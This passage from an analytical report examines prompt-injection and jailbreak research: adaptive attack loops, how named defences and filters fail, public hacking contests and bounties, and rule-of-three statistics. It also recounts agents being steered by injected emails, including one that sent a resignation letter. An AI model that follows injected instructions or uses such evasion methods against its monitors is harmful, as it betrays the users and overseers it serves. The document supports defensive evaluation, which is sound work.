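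The threat model determines which of these scores a builder should use. An attacker who can only send the shop email can control tool output but can't edit tool descriptions. If the builder later connects tools written by strangers, the second score matters too.

Debenedetti and colleagues warned against treating AgentDojo as a fixed test. They wrote that it is extremely easy to build a weak defence against any one specific attack, and they designed the benchmark so that researchers could add new attacks. Developers have often tested their defences only against the attacks that came with it.

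### The loop of an adaptive attack

In October 2025 a group from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zürich and other institutions published the most extensive adaptive test of published defences so far. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, describe the attacks as a loop with four steps:

1. *Propose.* Write one or more candidate texts.
2. *Score.* Try them on the defended system and measure how close each came to the attacker's goal.
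3. *Select.* Keep the most promising.
4. *Update.* Use the results to improve the way the next candidates are written, and start again.

They ran the loop in four ways. Gradient methods use a model's internal numbers to calculate which tokens to replace. Reinforcement learning trains an attacking model by rewarding it for attempts that score well. Search methods use a language model to rewrite earlier attempts. In the fourth method, people run the loop themselves.

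In the search, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the attacks and a second model graded each attempt from 1 to 10. The grades showed which failed attempts came close, which a simple pass-or-fail result would not. The search could query the defended system up to 800 times for each test case.

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can observe its internal calculations. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs or, at the third level, just the final text. Customers of a hosted model have black-box access.

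### Twelve defences

The researchers chose 12 defences, which fall into four families.

- *Prompting* defences add to the text that the model reads. Spotlighting uses special marks to separate trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside material. RPO adds a passage that a computer has tuned against known jailbreaks.
- *Training* defences (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign) train the model on examples of attacks.
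- *Filters* (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor) are separate classifiers that check text going into or out of the model.
- *Secret-knowledge* defences run a check that the attacker is not supposed to know about. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while it reads the suspect text, and raises an alarm if it fails to. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool call again, MELON concludes that the outside text caused it.

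The researchers tested eight of the defences on 80 AgentDojo cases. Each percentage is the share of cases in which the attacker achieved their goal.

| Defence | Family | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | as low as 1% | above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | 2% | 96% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% |
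| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% |
| MELON | Secret knowledge | 23% | 76%, or 95% with knowledge of the defence |

The tests used the filters with Gemini 2.5 Pro and MELON with Meta's Llama 3.3. The 2% figure for MetaSecAlign comes from its developers, and Nasr and colleagues got 5% when they repeated the static test on their own cases.

The other four defences needed different benchmarks. Reinforcement learning attacks succeeded in 98% of cases against RPO and in every case against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. Against Data Sentinel, they made the model do the attacker's task instead of the user's with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence.

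The results for fixed attacks are even less informative than the table suggests. The 1% comes from adding Spotlighting to MetaSecAlign, a model that already resisted nearly all the fixed attacks. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting reduced the success rate of fixed attacks only from 30% to 28%. GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, followed none of the fixed attacks even without a defence. A seller could have added any of the products to GPT-5 Mini and truthfully advertised a 0% attack success rate, although the adaptive search succeeded against the undefended model in 75% of cases.

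GPT-5 Mini is also the exception to the headline figures. The search succeeded against it in 47% of cases with Spotlighting and 49% with PIGuard, down substantially from 75%, so the defences do sometimes help. Nasr and colleagues believe that a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini too, but they did not test this.

The difference between MELON's two figures shows how much the defence depended on secrecy. Without any information about the defence, the search succeeded in 76% of cases, by finding texts that happened to trigger the malicious action only in the first run. When the attacking model was given a description of the defence, it wrote such texts deliberately, and the success rate rose to 95%. A tester who follows Kerckhoffs's principle would report the higher figure.

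Nasr and colleagues left out defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads any outside text, such as CaMeL, because the design of these defences would have blocked most of the chosen attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* is therefore evidence about defences that rely on a model or classifier to recognise or resist an attack. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a similar test for defences that check an agent's actions from outside the model, and leaves open whether they would withstand it.

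### The cost of false alarms

PIGuard stopped the most attacks of the four filters on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it made the agent much less useful. When nobody was attacking, the agent completed 74% of AgentDojo's user tasks without a filter and 39% with PIGuard. Protect AI reduced the agent's usefulness just as much and stopped fewer attacks. With PromptGuard the agent still completed 72% of the tasks, but the search succeeded in 94% of cases. Debenedetti and colleagues found in 2024 that a detector's many false alarms sharply reduced the agent's usefulness.

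Filters have trouble telling attacks from honest emails because honest emails contain instructions too. A customer's request to cancel one order and send the refund to a new card looks very like an attack. False alarms also outnumber real ones when attacks are rare. If one email in 10,000 is malicious and a filter wrongly blocks 1% of honest emails, it blocks about 100 honest emails for every malicious one it could catch. Tests of a filter therefore need to report the share of ordinary work that the product still completes alongside the attack success rate.

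### People compared with the search program

Nasr and colleagues also held an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote injections for AgentDojo tasks, watched the agent's reasoning and tool calls, and tried again. They did not know which defence, if any, they were facing. They found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on Prompt Sandwiching and 69 on MELON.

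The contest and the search program shared 29 combinations of task, model and defence. The search succeeded on 69% of them, while at least one participant broke every combination. This comparison favours the participants, because hundreds of them could try each combination while the search had a single run of up to 800 queries. Only three participants attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

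For a builder, the collective figure matters more, because anyone may email the shop and only one of them has to succeed. But the figure does not mean that each attempt was likely to work. In the MELON contest with GPT-5 on its medium reasoning setting, only 1.1% of submissions succeeded. If attempts were independent and each had a 1.1% chance, a hundred of them would have about a two-in-three chance of including a success:

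1 − 0.989^100 ≈ 0.67

A seller could honestly advertise that the product resisted 98.9% of attacks, and someone who sent a hundred emails would still probably get through.

### Attackers' budgets and access

A builder might object that real attackers lack these advantages. Nobody who emails a shop gets 800 graded attempts, and an outsider normally can't see how confident a filter was, information that was available to the search.

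Nasr and colleagues reply that they wanted to know whether the defences work, not how much computation it takes to break them. They add that security researchers traditionally assume a well-resourced attacker. They accept that a defence can be secure because breaking it takes too much computation, but only if the amount is beyond anyone's reach, as in cryptography. They do not think a defence qualifies if a rented cluster of processors can break it in 24 hours.

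Their results weaken the objection about budgets. Successful searches took a median of 13 to 46 queries against Gemini 2.5 Pro, depending on the defence, and 38 to 110 against GPT-5 Mini. These medians exclude failed searches, but they show that many attacks needed far fewer than 800 attempts. A builder who relies on attackers giving up early would have to notice and block somebody after about a dozen strange emails.

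The objection about access is stronger against an earlier paper, *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, March 2025). The researchers tested eight defences for agents, including detectors, warnings to the model, paraphrasing of outside text and extra training. Their adaptive attacks succeeded in more than half of 100 test cases against every defence. One detector flagged 61% of the original attacks on one agent but only 1% of the adaptive ones.

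Zhan and colleagues had white-box access to both the agents and the defences, and the agents ran on two small open models, Vicuna 7B and Llama 3 8B. An attacker cannot calculate gradients for a hosted model, and attacks developed on an open model mostly fail when used on a hosted one. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, selected gradient attacks that had worked on a small open model and tried them on larger ones. Fewer than 2% succeeded against GPT-5 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at most 8% against Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paper by Zhan and colleagues is therefore weak evidence about a product on a hosted model, though it is good evidence that a static test can mislead.

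The search and the human attacks required freedom to experiment, but not access to the model's parameters. An attacker can often get that freedom by becoming a customer. A criminal who wants to rob the shop can buy the same assistant from the builder, set it up with an invented shop and practise on it, seeing every reply and every refund. Munro's firm bought some Bitfi wallets and studied them in much the same way. Practice is harder if the builder vets its customers or the product is unique to one client, and the builder can state this in a bounded claim. Such a claim might cover an outsider who sees only the shop's replies and sends at most 20 emails before somebody intervenes. A red team would test the claim under the same limits.

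### Results on newer models

The models in *The Attacker Moves Second* date from 2025 or earlier, and suppliers have since trained their models to resist injection better. Work from 2026 supports the method but reports more mixed success rates.

Hofer and colleagues, two of whom had worked on AgentDojo, ran an adaptive search against GPT-5 on 80 AgentDojo pairs. Their best attack succeeded in 4.7% of attempts, compared with 45% against a small open model. But they repeated the search four times, and for 30% of the pairs at least one run produced a working attack. The 30% figure is the relevant one for someone whose attacker can start over rather than attack only once.

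The strength of the attacking model also mattered. The 4.7% came from attacks that GPT-5 wrote to work across many tasks. When the smaller GPT-5 Mini wrote them, the figure was 0.4%. An adaptive test therefore measures a defence against the attackers available at the time, so its result may go out of date when a better model is released, even if the product never changes. None of the general-purpose attacks on GPT-5 worked in the travel setting, which the researchers had kept out of the attack's development.

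The number of rounds can also decide the outcome. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li built a benchmark of 21 scenarios in which an attacking model can change its approach after each reply. The attack succeeded between 0% and 1% of the time when they counted only the attacking model's first message. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) ran campaigns of 500 rounds. The strongest defences that relied on the model held for 247 to 277 rounds and then failed almost completely, so a test that stopped at round 200 would have missed the failures.

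In the same campaigns, by contrast, systems that filtered the model's output leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. This result is compatible with Glukhov and colleagues' theorem that no useful filter can rule out every possible code, because the attackers may not have found a code that worked. Still, output filtering, which is a check outside the model, had the best result of any defence in these adaptive tests.

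The most recent evidence comes from *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026). It reports that recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude now follow fewer than 1% of the attacks people wrote for a public contest when someone replays them. Replaying old attacks is a static test, however. The researchers still got injections past four versions of Gemini with a new set of tasks and a new adaptive attacker. They had switched off Google's protections around the model, so this result applies to the model alone and not to Google's products.

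According to the paper, most researchers also keep the code and attacking models for adaptive attacks private because criminals could use them, so almost none of the attacks can be repeated when a new model comes out. A builder's claim that nobody has broken the newest model with the method of *The Attacker Moves Second* may therefore be true only because nobody outside the original group has been able to run it.

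### Changing the supplier

One broad jailbreak test suggests that renting a different model can help a great deal when a builder's assistant fails a test, but that it doesn't solve the problem. Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, rewrote harmful requests as verse and sent them to 25 models from nine suppliers. Twenty handwritten poems produced unsafe answers 62% of the time on average. The researchers sent each poem to each model once and revised none, so the test was static, but the suppliers had evidently not prepared for this style of attack.

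The handwritten poems have no prose versions to compare them with. For a controlled comparison, the researchers had a model turn 1,200 standard harmful requests into verse. The share of unsafe answers rose from 8% for the prose to 43% for the verse, and it rose for all nine suppliers. The sizes of the increases were very different:

| Supplier | Unsafe answers to prose | Unsafe answers to verse |
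|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% |
| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% |
| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% |
| xAI | 11.9% | 35.0% |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% |
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% |

"Universal" in the paper's title is too strong. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 gave fewer unsafe answers to verse than to prose, and OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano refused all twenty handwritten poems. A builder who moved from DeepSeek to Anthropic would have cut this attack's success rate from 72% to 5%, a worthwhile reduction. But 5% of 1,200 requests is about 60 unsafe answers, enough to refute a categorical claim. The attacks are jailbreaks, so they don't show that a stranger's email can trigger a refund. The paper was a preprint that had not been peer reviewed when *Adversarial versification in portuguese as a jailbreak operator in LLMs* (2025) discussed it that December.

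Bisconti and colleagues tested models with their suppliers' default settings and without the extra filters that a builder might add. An Anthropic spokesperson made a related point about the company's own layers of protection, saying that "bypassing one doesn't bypass the others" (*Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, a New York Times article republished by The Star in 2026). This is a reasonable objection to treating a jailbroken model as a broken product, but it does not show that the other layers would hold. When Nasr and colleagues combined several filters, their attacks still got through.

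### Errors by automated judges

Code can check whether a simulated bank has paid out money, but it can't judge whether a model's answer to a poem is harmful. Bisconti and colleagues had three language models judge about 60,000 answers, and counted an answer as unsafe if at least two of them did. All three judges were also among the 25 models tested, and one had written the verse versions of the prompts. To check the judges, people labelled 600 of the answers, and the researchers report strong agreement.

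The judges were told to count any willing engagement with a harmful request as unsafe, even if the answer would not have helped a criminal. The researchers acknowledge that model judges tend to rate too many answers as unsafe. They nevertheless call their figures a likely lower bound, because they judged conservatively. The ranking of suppliers is probably more reliable than the exact percentages, since the gap between 72% and 5% is too large for modest judging errors to explain.

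Hofer and colleagues measured how often a language model used as a judge wrongly reports that an attack succeeded. Their search used GPT-5 Mini to judge whether each attack was working, and AgentDojo's code then checked the actual results. The judge missed no successful attacks, but only 52% of the successes it reported were real on the small open model, and only 29% on GPT-5. Publishing the judge's count would have overstated the number of successful attacks almost twofold for the first model and more than threefold for the second.

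An adaptive attack can make scoring errors worse, because it keeps whatever scores well. While attacking StruQ, Nasr and colleagues found that their attacking model had begun to repeat one string many times. The repeated string scored highly but gave no information about the defence, so they checked all their successful attacks by hand. In the contest, even AgentDojo's code sometimes gave the wrong result, and human judges ruled on appeals.

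A judge can also err in the seller's favor by missing successful attacks. A company that tests its own product with such a judge will report an attack success rate that is too low, even if it is acting in good faith. The classifier that blocks attacks in the product is a particularly poor judge, because it will miss the same attacks it failed to block.

A tester can check the shop's refund limit without model judges by counting refunds in the payment company's records. No such record exists for a claim that the assistant never writes anything harmful, so people have to read at least a sample of its replies. The seller also has to define "harmful" beforehand.

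## Public hacking contests and what zero successes show

A public contest pays anyone who can break a system, so it draws attackers a laboratory would never have thought to hire. If nobody wins, the result is hard to interpret because the organiser has only a count of failed attempts, as Oracle did. In a recent example, the target was an agent that read emails from strangers, much like the shop's assistant.

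### Six thousand emails to one assistant

In February 2026 Fernando Irarrázaval gave an agent called Fiu an email address and invited readers of Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, to make it leak a secret (Irarrázaval 2026, *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*). Fiu ran on OpenClaw, software that turns a language model into a personal assistant, and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The secret was in a file that Fiu could read. The only special defence was about fifteen lines of instructions, which forbade Fiu to reveal the file or to follow emailed requests to change its own files, run commands or send data elsewhere.

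Contestants could attack only by email, according to the contest's page, hackmyclaw (2026). The rules banned attacking the server and flooding the mailbox. The first person to send Irarrázaval the contents of the file would win a prize, which sponsors eventually raised to $1,000.

After three days, Irarrázaval had 4,000 emails from 1,600 senders. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reported in June that about 2,000 people had made about 6,000 attempts by the end, and that nobody had obtained the secret. Many of the emails were crude, but others were fake support tickets or came from people posing as someone in authority. Irarrázaval thought these came closer to working, though he does not say how he judged that.

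His account also describes several ways the contest was easier to defend than a real mailbox. Contestants whose attacks failed got no reply, because answering every email would have cost too much. Without replies, they could not tell how close an attack had come to working, so they could not repeatedly score and revise their attacks, the method that broke most defences in the laboratory. Fiu could send email but was instructed not to without its owner's approval. A winning email had to overcome that instruction as well as the one protecting the file.

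Fiu also had plenty of warning. Around the 500th email, it wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a coordinated security exercise. When people wrote to congratulate it on reaching the top of Hacker News, it told one of them that congratulations could be a way to build rapport before asking for secrets. After a few hundred attacks it began to skip emails that looked like more of the same, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. The contest page says that Fiu later checked its mail only every three hours, so it would have found many attacks waiting together. A malicious email to the shop would arrive among ordinary complaints and orders, so the assistant would have no such warning.

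The contest also did not measure how much legitimate email Fiu could still handle, and it did not count every kind of harm. The flood of email and Fiu's rapid requests led Google to suspend the account, which took three days to restore. The rules excluded flooding, so this did not count as a win, but a shop that lost its assistant for three days would probably consider the attack successful.

Irarrázaval thought a patient attacker who exchanged 20 emails with the assistant would be more dangerous than someone who sent 20 variations at once. He also wanted to test weaker models, since he believed the strength of Opus 4.6 was probably why nobody had succeeded. Elsewhere in the post, he credited the fifteen lines of instructions. He used only one model and one set of instructions, so the contest cannot show how much each contributed.

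### The rule of three

Suppose that every attempt has the same probability p of success and that no attempt affects another. The probability that n attempts all fail is then (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives, for small p,

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

For 6,000 failures and no successes, the upper bound on the success rate is 3/6,000, or 0.05%. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing 6,000 failures in a row would have been less than 5%. The true rate could be much lower than the bound, or even zero.

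At a rate of p, the probability that at least one of m future attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^m

For p = 0.05% and 10,000 attempts, this is 1 − (1 − 0.0005)^10,000, or about 99%. Lower rates give very different answers, and the contest can't tell us which of them is right:

| True success rate per attempt | Chance that 6,000 attempts all fail | Chance that 10,000 more include a success |
|---|---|---|
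| 0.05% | 5% | 99% |
| 0.01% | 55% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 94% | 10% |
| 0 | 100% | 0% |

A builder might want evidence that 10,000 future attacks have a 95% chance of all failing. The success rate would have to be below about 0.0005%. By the rule of three, showing that would take nearly 600,000 attacks without a success, or about 58 for every future attack the builder wants to cover.

### Emails, people and future attackers

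The 0.05% figure relies on the 6,000 emails being independent trials, which they were not. One person sent 20 variations in four minutes, and all 20 were likely to fail if the idea behind them was bad. Fiu's memory also linked emails from different people, because early attacks made it more suspicious of later ones. Fiu skipped some emails, and those barely tested it.

Counting people instead of emails solves the first of these problems. With no success among 2,000 people, the upper bound is 3/2,000, or 0.15% per person, for people who send about three emails each. At that rate, another thousand contestants would have a 78% chance of including a winner. This calculation still treats the 2,000 people as independent, although they all wrote to the same wary assistant. If its wariness decided every outcome, the contest was closer to a single failed trial, which gives no useful bound.

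Both calculations also assume that future attackers will resemble the contestants, who were volunteers competing for a modest prize. But thieves choose their targets, and some will choose the shop because they already have a technique they expect to work on it. Once somebody publishes a technique that works, the success rate rises for everybody who copies it, and nobody can predict when that will happen by counting earlier failures.

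Willison took the result as a sign that suppliers' training has made prompt injection much harder, which matched his own experience. He still advised against deploying a system in which an injection could do irreversible damage, since 6,000 failures do not guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would fail. Zero successes are good evidence that an ordinary stranger with a few emails will not get this assistant to reveal its secret, but weak evidence that an expert who can practise would also fail.

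### Contests with thousands of successes

A contest held a year earlier drew about as many participants, and many of their attacks succeeded. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports on the contest, which ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025 on a platform owned by the security company Gray Swan AI. Britain's AI Security Institute and several model suppliers sponsored it, and the prizes totalled $171,800. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on agents running on 22 models, in 44 simulated scenarios such as shopping and handling medical records. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, including at least one against every model in every type of behaviour tested.

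That is about 900 attempts per person, compared with three in Irarrázaval's contest. Participants also saw the agent's response immediately and could revise their attempts. About 3.4% of attempts succeeded. At that rate, Irarrázaval would have counted about 200 leaks. The paper's headline rates are higher, 27% for indirect injections and 6% for direct ones, because the researchers divided successes by user sessions, not attempts.

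Zou and colleagues then replayed 4,700 of the best attacks against 19 models. One attack per scenario broke 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model, and ten per scenario broke nearly all of them for most models. These figures apply to an attacker who starts with a collection of proven attacks, which anyone can do once such a collection leaks.

The models in that contest are now old, but Gray Swan has since run another with 13 newer ones. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the results. Over three weeks, 464 people competing for a $40,000 prize pool made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Success was harder than in the earlier contest because, in most scenarios, the agent had to carry out the harmful action and also give the user a final answer with no sign of it. The success rate per attempt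 ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Opus 4.5 was the predecessor of the model behind Fiu. At its attack success rate of 0.5%, Irarrázaval's 6,000 emails would have produced about 30 leaks, and the chance of none would have been almost zero. The newer model may be more resistant, but the conditions also differed greatly. Gray Swan's contestants saw the whole conversation up to the point of attack, knew which action they had to cause, and could try repeatedly before submitting anything. The actions were also less conspicuous. For example, one was marking an email about a contract deadline as read, a routine task for an email assistant, whereas Fiu's instructions named the forbidden file.

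Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to a single message, not as a forecast of real attacks. But contestants could inject text in only one turn, so the contest did not test the kind of attacker Irarrázaval worried about, one who patiently sends a series of messages.

For every model, the number of successes grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. Contestants were not running out of attacks when the contest ended, so a longer contest would probably have produced more successes. In 12,000 attempts on Opus 4.5, they broke 13 of the 37 scenarios included in the results. They had no successes on the other 24, which is the same kind of result as Irarrázaval's.

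The results also depended heavily on a few people. One participant wrote all 63 successful versions of a single template, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Without that participant, the contest would have made several models look safer. This is another reason to distrust the rule of three here, because it assumes every contestant is equally likely to succeed, while a handful of experts may account for most of the danger.

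Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models when the researchers replayed them. None of the attacks taken from a much weaker model, Qwen3 VL, worked on Opus 4.5. Thousands of failures by easy attacks are therefore weak evidence that difficult ones would fail. When attacks on the Claude and GPT models were replayed against the same model they had originally beaten, they succeeded at least half of the time but not always, so someone who emailed Fiu once with such an attack might have failed through bad luck.

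Gray Swan has held further rounds up to August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The report also describes a three-week bounty for indirect injections against production agents, which include the software around the model as well as the model. These agents are closer to what a builder sells, so the bounty's results would be more relevant to a builder's claim.

### Anthropic's bounties for jailbreaks

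Anthropic has used public contests to test its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters that screen users' messages and the model's answers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on synthetic examples that a model generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden topics.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) report the first contest, which Anthropic ran with HackerOne, a company that organises rewards for finding security flaws. They invited 405 of the 800 applicants, and about 183 took an active part. The participants knew how the defence was built and tried to get ten forbidden questions answered. They could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all questions in the field. For most of the contest, they could revise a submission once, after learning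 which answers had passed.

An answer counted if it contained at least half of the relevant detail that a model without safeguards would give. After an estimated 4,720 hours of work, none of the 113 reports met that standard on all ten questions, though nine met it on more than six. Anthropic still paid out $95,000 in total, because the rewards rose with the number of questions answered.

Anthropic had set the filters so strictly that they would have refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, its chat service. The researchers acknowledged that this was impractical and built a version that raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, but the contestants had not attacked that version.

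One report at first appeared to contain answers to every question. The investigators found that a programming error had let through up to 128 tokens of an answer after the filter had flagged it. They excluded the report because the classifier itself had worked. That is reasonable in a study of classifiers, but a customer would still have received the forbidden text, so a builder who advertised the whole system as unhackable would have had to count it as a successful hack.

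A public demonstration with eight questions followed from 3 to 10 February 2025. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* describes the aim as finding a universal jailbreak, and *Anthropic develops robust defense against universal jailbreaks* puts the top reward at $20,000. HackerOne reported that 339 people took part in over 300,000 exchanges and that four teams earned $55,000 for universal, near-universal or multiple jailbreaks.

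The two results may be consistent. With no winner among 183 active participants, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.6% on each person's chance of winning. Four winning teams among 339 people is about 1.2%, which is within that bound. If each person in the first group had had a 1.2% chance of winning, there would still have been an 11% chance of no winner. The comparison is rough because teams are not individuals and the questions and rules had changed. Still, a group of 183 is too small to establish much about a skill that perhaps one person in a hundred has.

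### What later classifiers changed

Further tests exposed two weaknesses in the older design. Users could scatter a forbidden request through harmless text for the model to reassemble, or have the model disguise its answer so that a filter reading only the answer would miss it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, responded with a filter that reads the answer together with the request. Glukhov and colleagues' all-or-nothing theorem does not apply to this kind of check.

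To save money, a later version screens all traffic with a cheap first stage and sends only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. In the production version, the first stage is a probe on the model's internal activations. That version refused 0.05% of queries in a month-long trial on real traffic.

Anthropic paid attackers to test each version. A "high-risk vulnerability" here is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

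| Version | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| Request and answer read together | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 |

Four of the 13 attacks on the older design got answers to all eight questions, and finding them took an average of 27 hours. One attack on the second version also got all eight answers, after 100 hours. Nobody in the bounty programme got all eight from the last two versions.

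Cunningham and colleagues call the production version the most robust, but one vulnerability in 198,000 queries is too little evidence to rank it. If it were as vulnerable as the two-stage version, testers would still find one vulnerability or none in that many queries almost half of the time. If it were no better than the older design, the chance would be about 12%. Anthropic also changed the questions and rewards between tests, which makes the results harder to compare. Taken together, the three newer versions do look better than the older design.

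The two-stage version is the clearest example of how zero successes can mislead. Paid contestants sent it 569,000 queries without finding a universal jailbreak. But Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. A seller who knew only the contest result could have advertised a perfect record for a system that experts could break.

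For the production version, Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* makes the careful claim that there is "no universal jailbreak yet discovered". Attackers found none in 1,736 hours, so by the rule of three the upper bound is about one per 580 hours, if all hours are equally productive. Four people working full time would reach 580 hours in less than a month. A bank or a government could reasonably ask whether its attackers would spend that long.

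### Terms that make a contest informative

| Contest | Prizes | Feedback to attackers | Duration | Success meant | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email assistant, 2026 | $1,000 | None after a failure | More than a week | Obtaining one secret file | None |
| Agents, spring 2025 | $171,800 in all | Immediate | 30 days | Any of 44 policy violations | Over 62,000 |
| Agents, hidden attacks | $40,000 in all | Immediate | Three weeks | Harmful action, usually concealed | 8,648 |
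| Classifiers, first bounty | Up to $15,000 | One revision after results | About 4,720 hours of work | Ten answers by one method | None |
| Classifiers, public demo | Up to $20,000 | Replies in the chat | Eight days | Universal, near-universal or multiple jailbreaks | Four teams paid |

Both contests with no successes defined success narrowly and gave attackers little feedback. Bitfi's bounty was even narrower, paying for only one kind of attack on its wallet. When Anthropic announced its first result, Willison was disappointed that only a universal jailbreak would count, since a method that got answers to some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues argue that a few answers are of limited use because someone without expertise needs reliable help with almost every step of making a weapon. That argument is sensible for weapons but does not apply to the shop,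 which loses money on the first false refund.

A contest also needs some evidence that its participants can hack a model. In Gray Swan's contests, the same people attacked many models under disguised names, so the 0.5% attack success rate for Opus 4.5 can be compared with 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If Irarrázaval had put a weaker model behind a second address, as he later wished he had, and contestants had hacked it within an hour, their failure at the first address would have been much stronger evidence that the first model was hard to hack. If they had failed at both, the contest's design or participants would probably have explained the result better than the first model's resistance.

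Prize money affects who enters and what they do with a discovery. A thief who could take $50,000 from the shop in false refunds has no reason to reveal the method for $1,000. A larger prize helps, but it may still not attract the best attacks if weaker ones also win it. Sharma and colleagues suspect that this happened in their first contest, because participants could collect the reward for answers half as detailed as an unprotected model's and had no incentive to go further.

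The shop's builder could run a better contest at moderate cost. Each participant would get a separate copy of the assistant, with an invented shop and play money, so that one person's attacks could not make another person's copy more cautious. The assistant would answer emails as it does for customers, and a weaker model would run alongside for comparison. Honest orders would arrive throughout to check that the assistant still did its job. Any false refund would count as a successful attack, whichever component was at fault. If 300 experienced testers sent 20 emails each and none obtained a refund, the builder could report an upper bound of 1% per tester. If 100 attackers of the same skill each succeeded at that rate, there would be a 63% chance that at least one of them obtained a refund.

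## What model suppliers report about their own models

Few builders could pay 300 experienced testers to attack an invented shop. Model suppliers test on a much larger scale and publish the results in system cards, which are reports on a model's tests and safeguards. Citing a supplier's card is free, so a seller who has to defend the word "unhackable" may well point to one, although the suppliers themselves make more cautious claims.

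### Suppliers' statements about prompt injection

OpenAI's web browser, Atlas, contains an agent that can read pages, click and type, using the accounts its user has logged into. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) calls prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it with scams aimed at people. OpenAI hopes that users will one day trust the agent as they would a competent, security-aware colleague. That standard is modest, since fraudsters sometimes deceive competent colleagues, and companies limit what one employee can approve.

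Anthropic's statements range from cautious to confident. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a test in which an adaptive attacker succeeded 1% of the time, and treats that rate as a meaningful risk. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Anthropic employee Boris Cherny, who wrote when Claude Opus 5 was released in July 2026 that the success rate "drops to ~0" with several layers of defence. Those layers were the model's training, probes that look for injections, and the Auto Mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A builder who rents the model alone gets only the training.

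The Decoder's headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, is a stronger claim than Anthropic made. In the test it refers to, no attack on a browser agent succeeded in 129 scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of what attackers will try, by the rule of three attacks could still succeed in up to 2.3% of scenarios.

Google announced autonomous systems that detect and respond to threats in real time. According to PYMNTS, Microsoft combines hardened instructions, a detector called Prompt Shields, and spotlighting, the marking technique that adaptive attacks defeated in over 95% of cases. Microsoft has also developed FIDES, which PYMNTS describes as preventing indirect prompt injection deterministically, meaning every time. This is a much stronger claim, but it concerns software that tracks where information came from and restricts what it can influence,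 so it does not depend on the model resisting attacks.

### OpenAI's automated attacker

OpenAI published its December statement after updating Atlas against a new class of injections that its own automated attacker had discovered. The attacker is a language model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning.

While working out an attack, the attacking model can send a draft to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on the draft and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacking model then revises the draft and tries again, several times if necessary, before it settles on a final version. Reinforcement learning suits the task because a goal such as a bank transfer takes many steps, and it is clear only after the last one whether the attack has succeeded.

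In one example, the attacker planted a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and instead sent a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. OpenAI reports that some attacks steered the agent through hundreds of steps, and that the attacker used strategies that had not appeared in human testing or outside reports.

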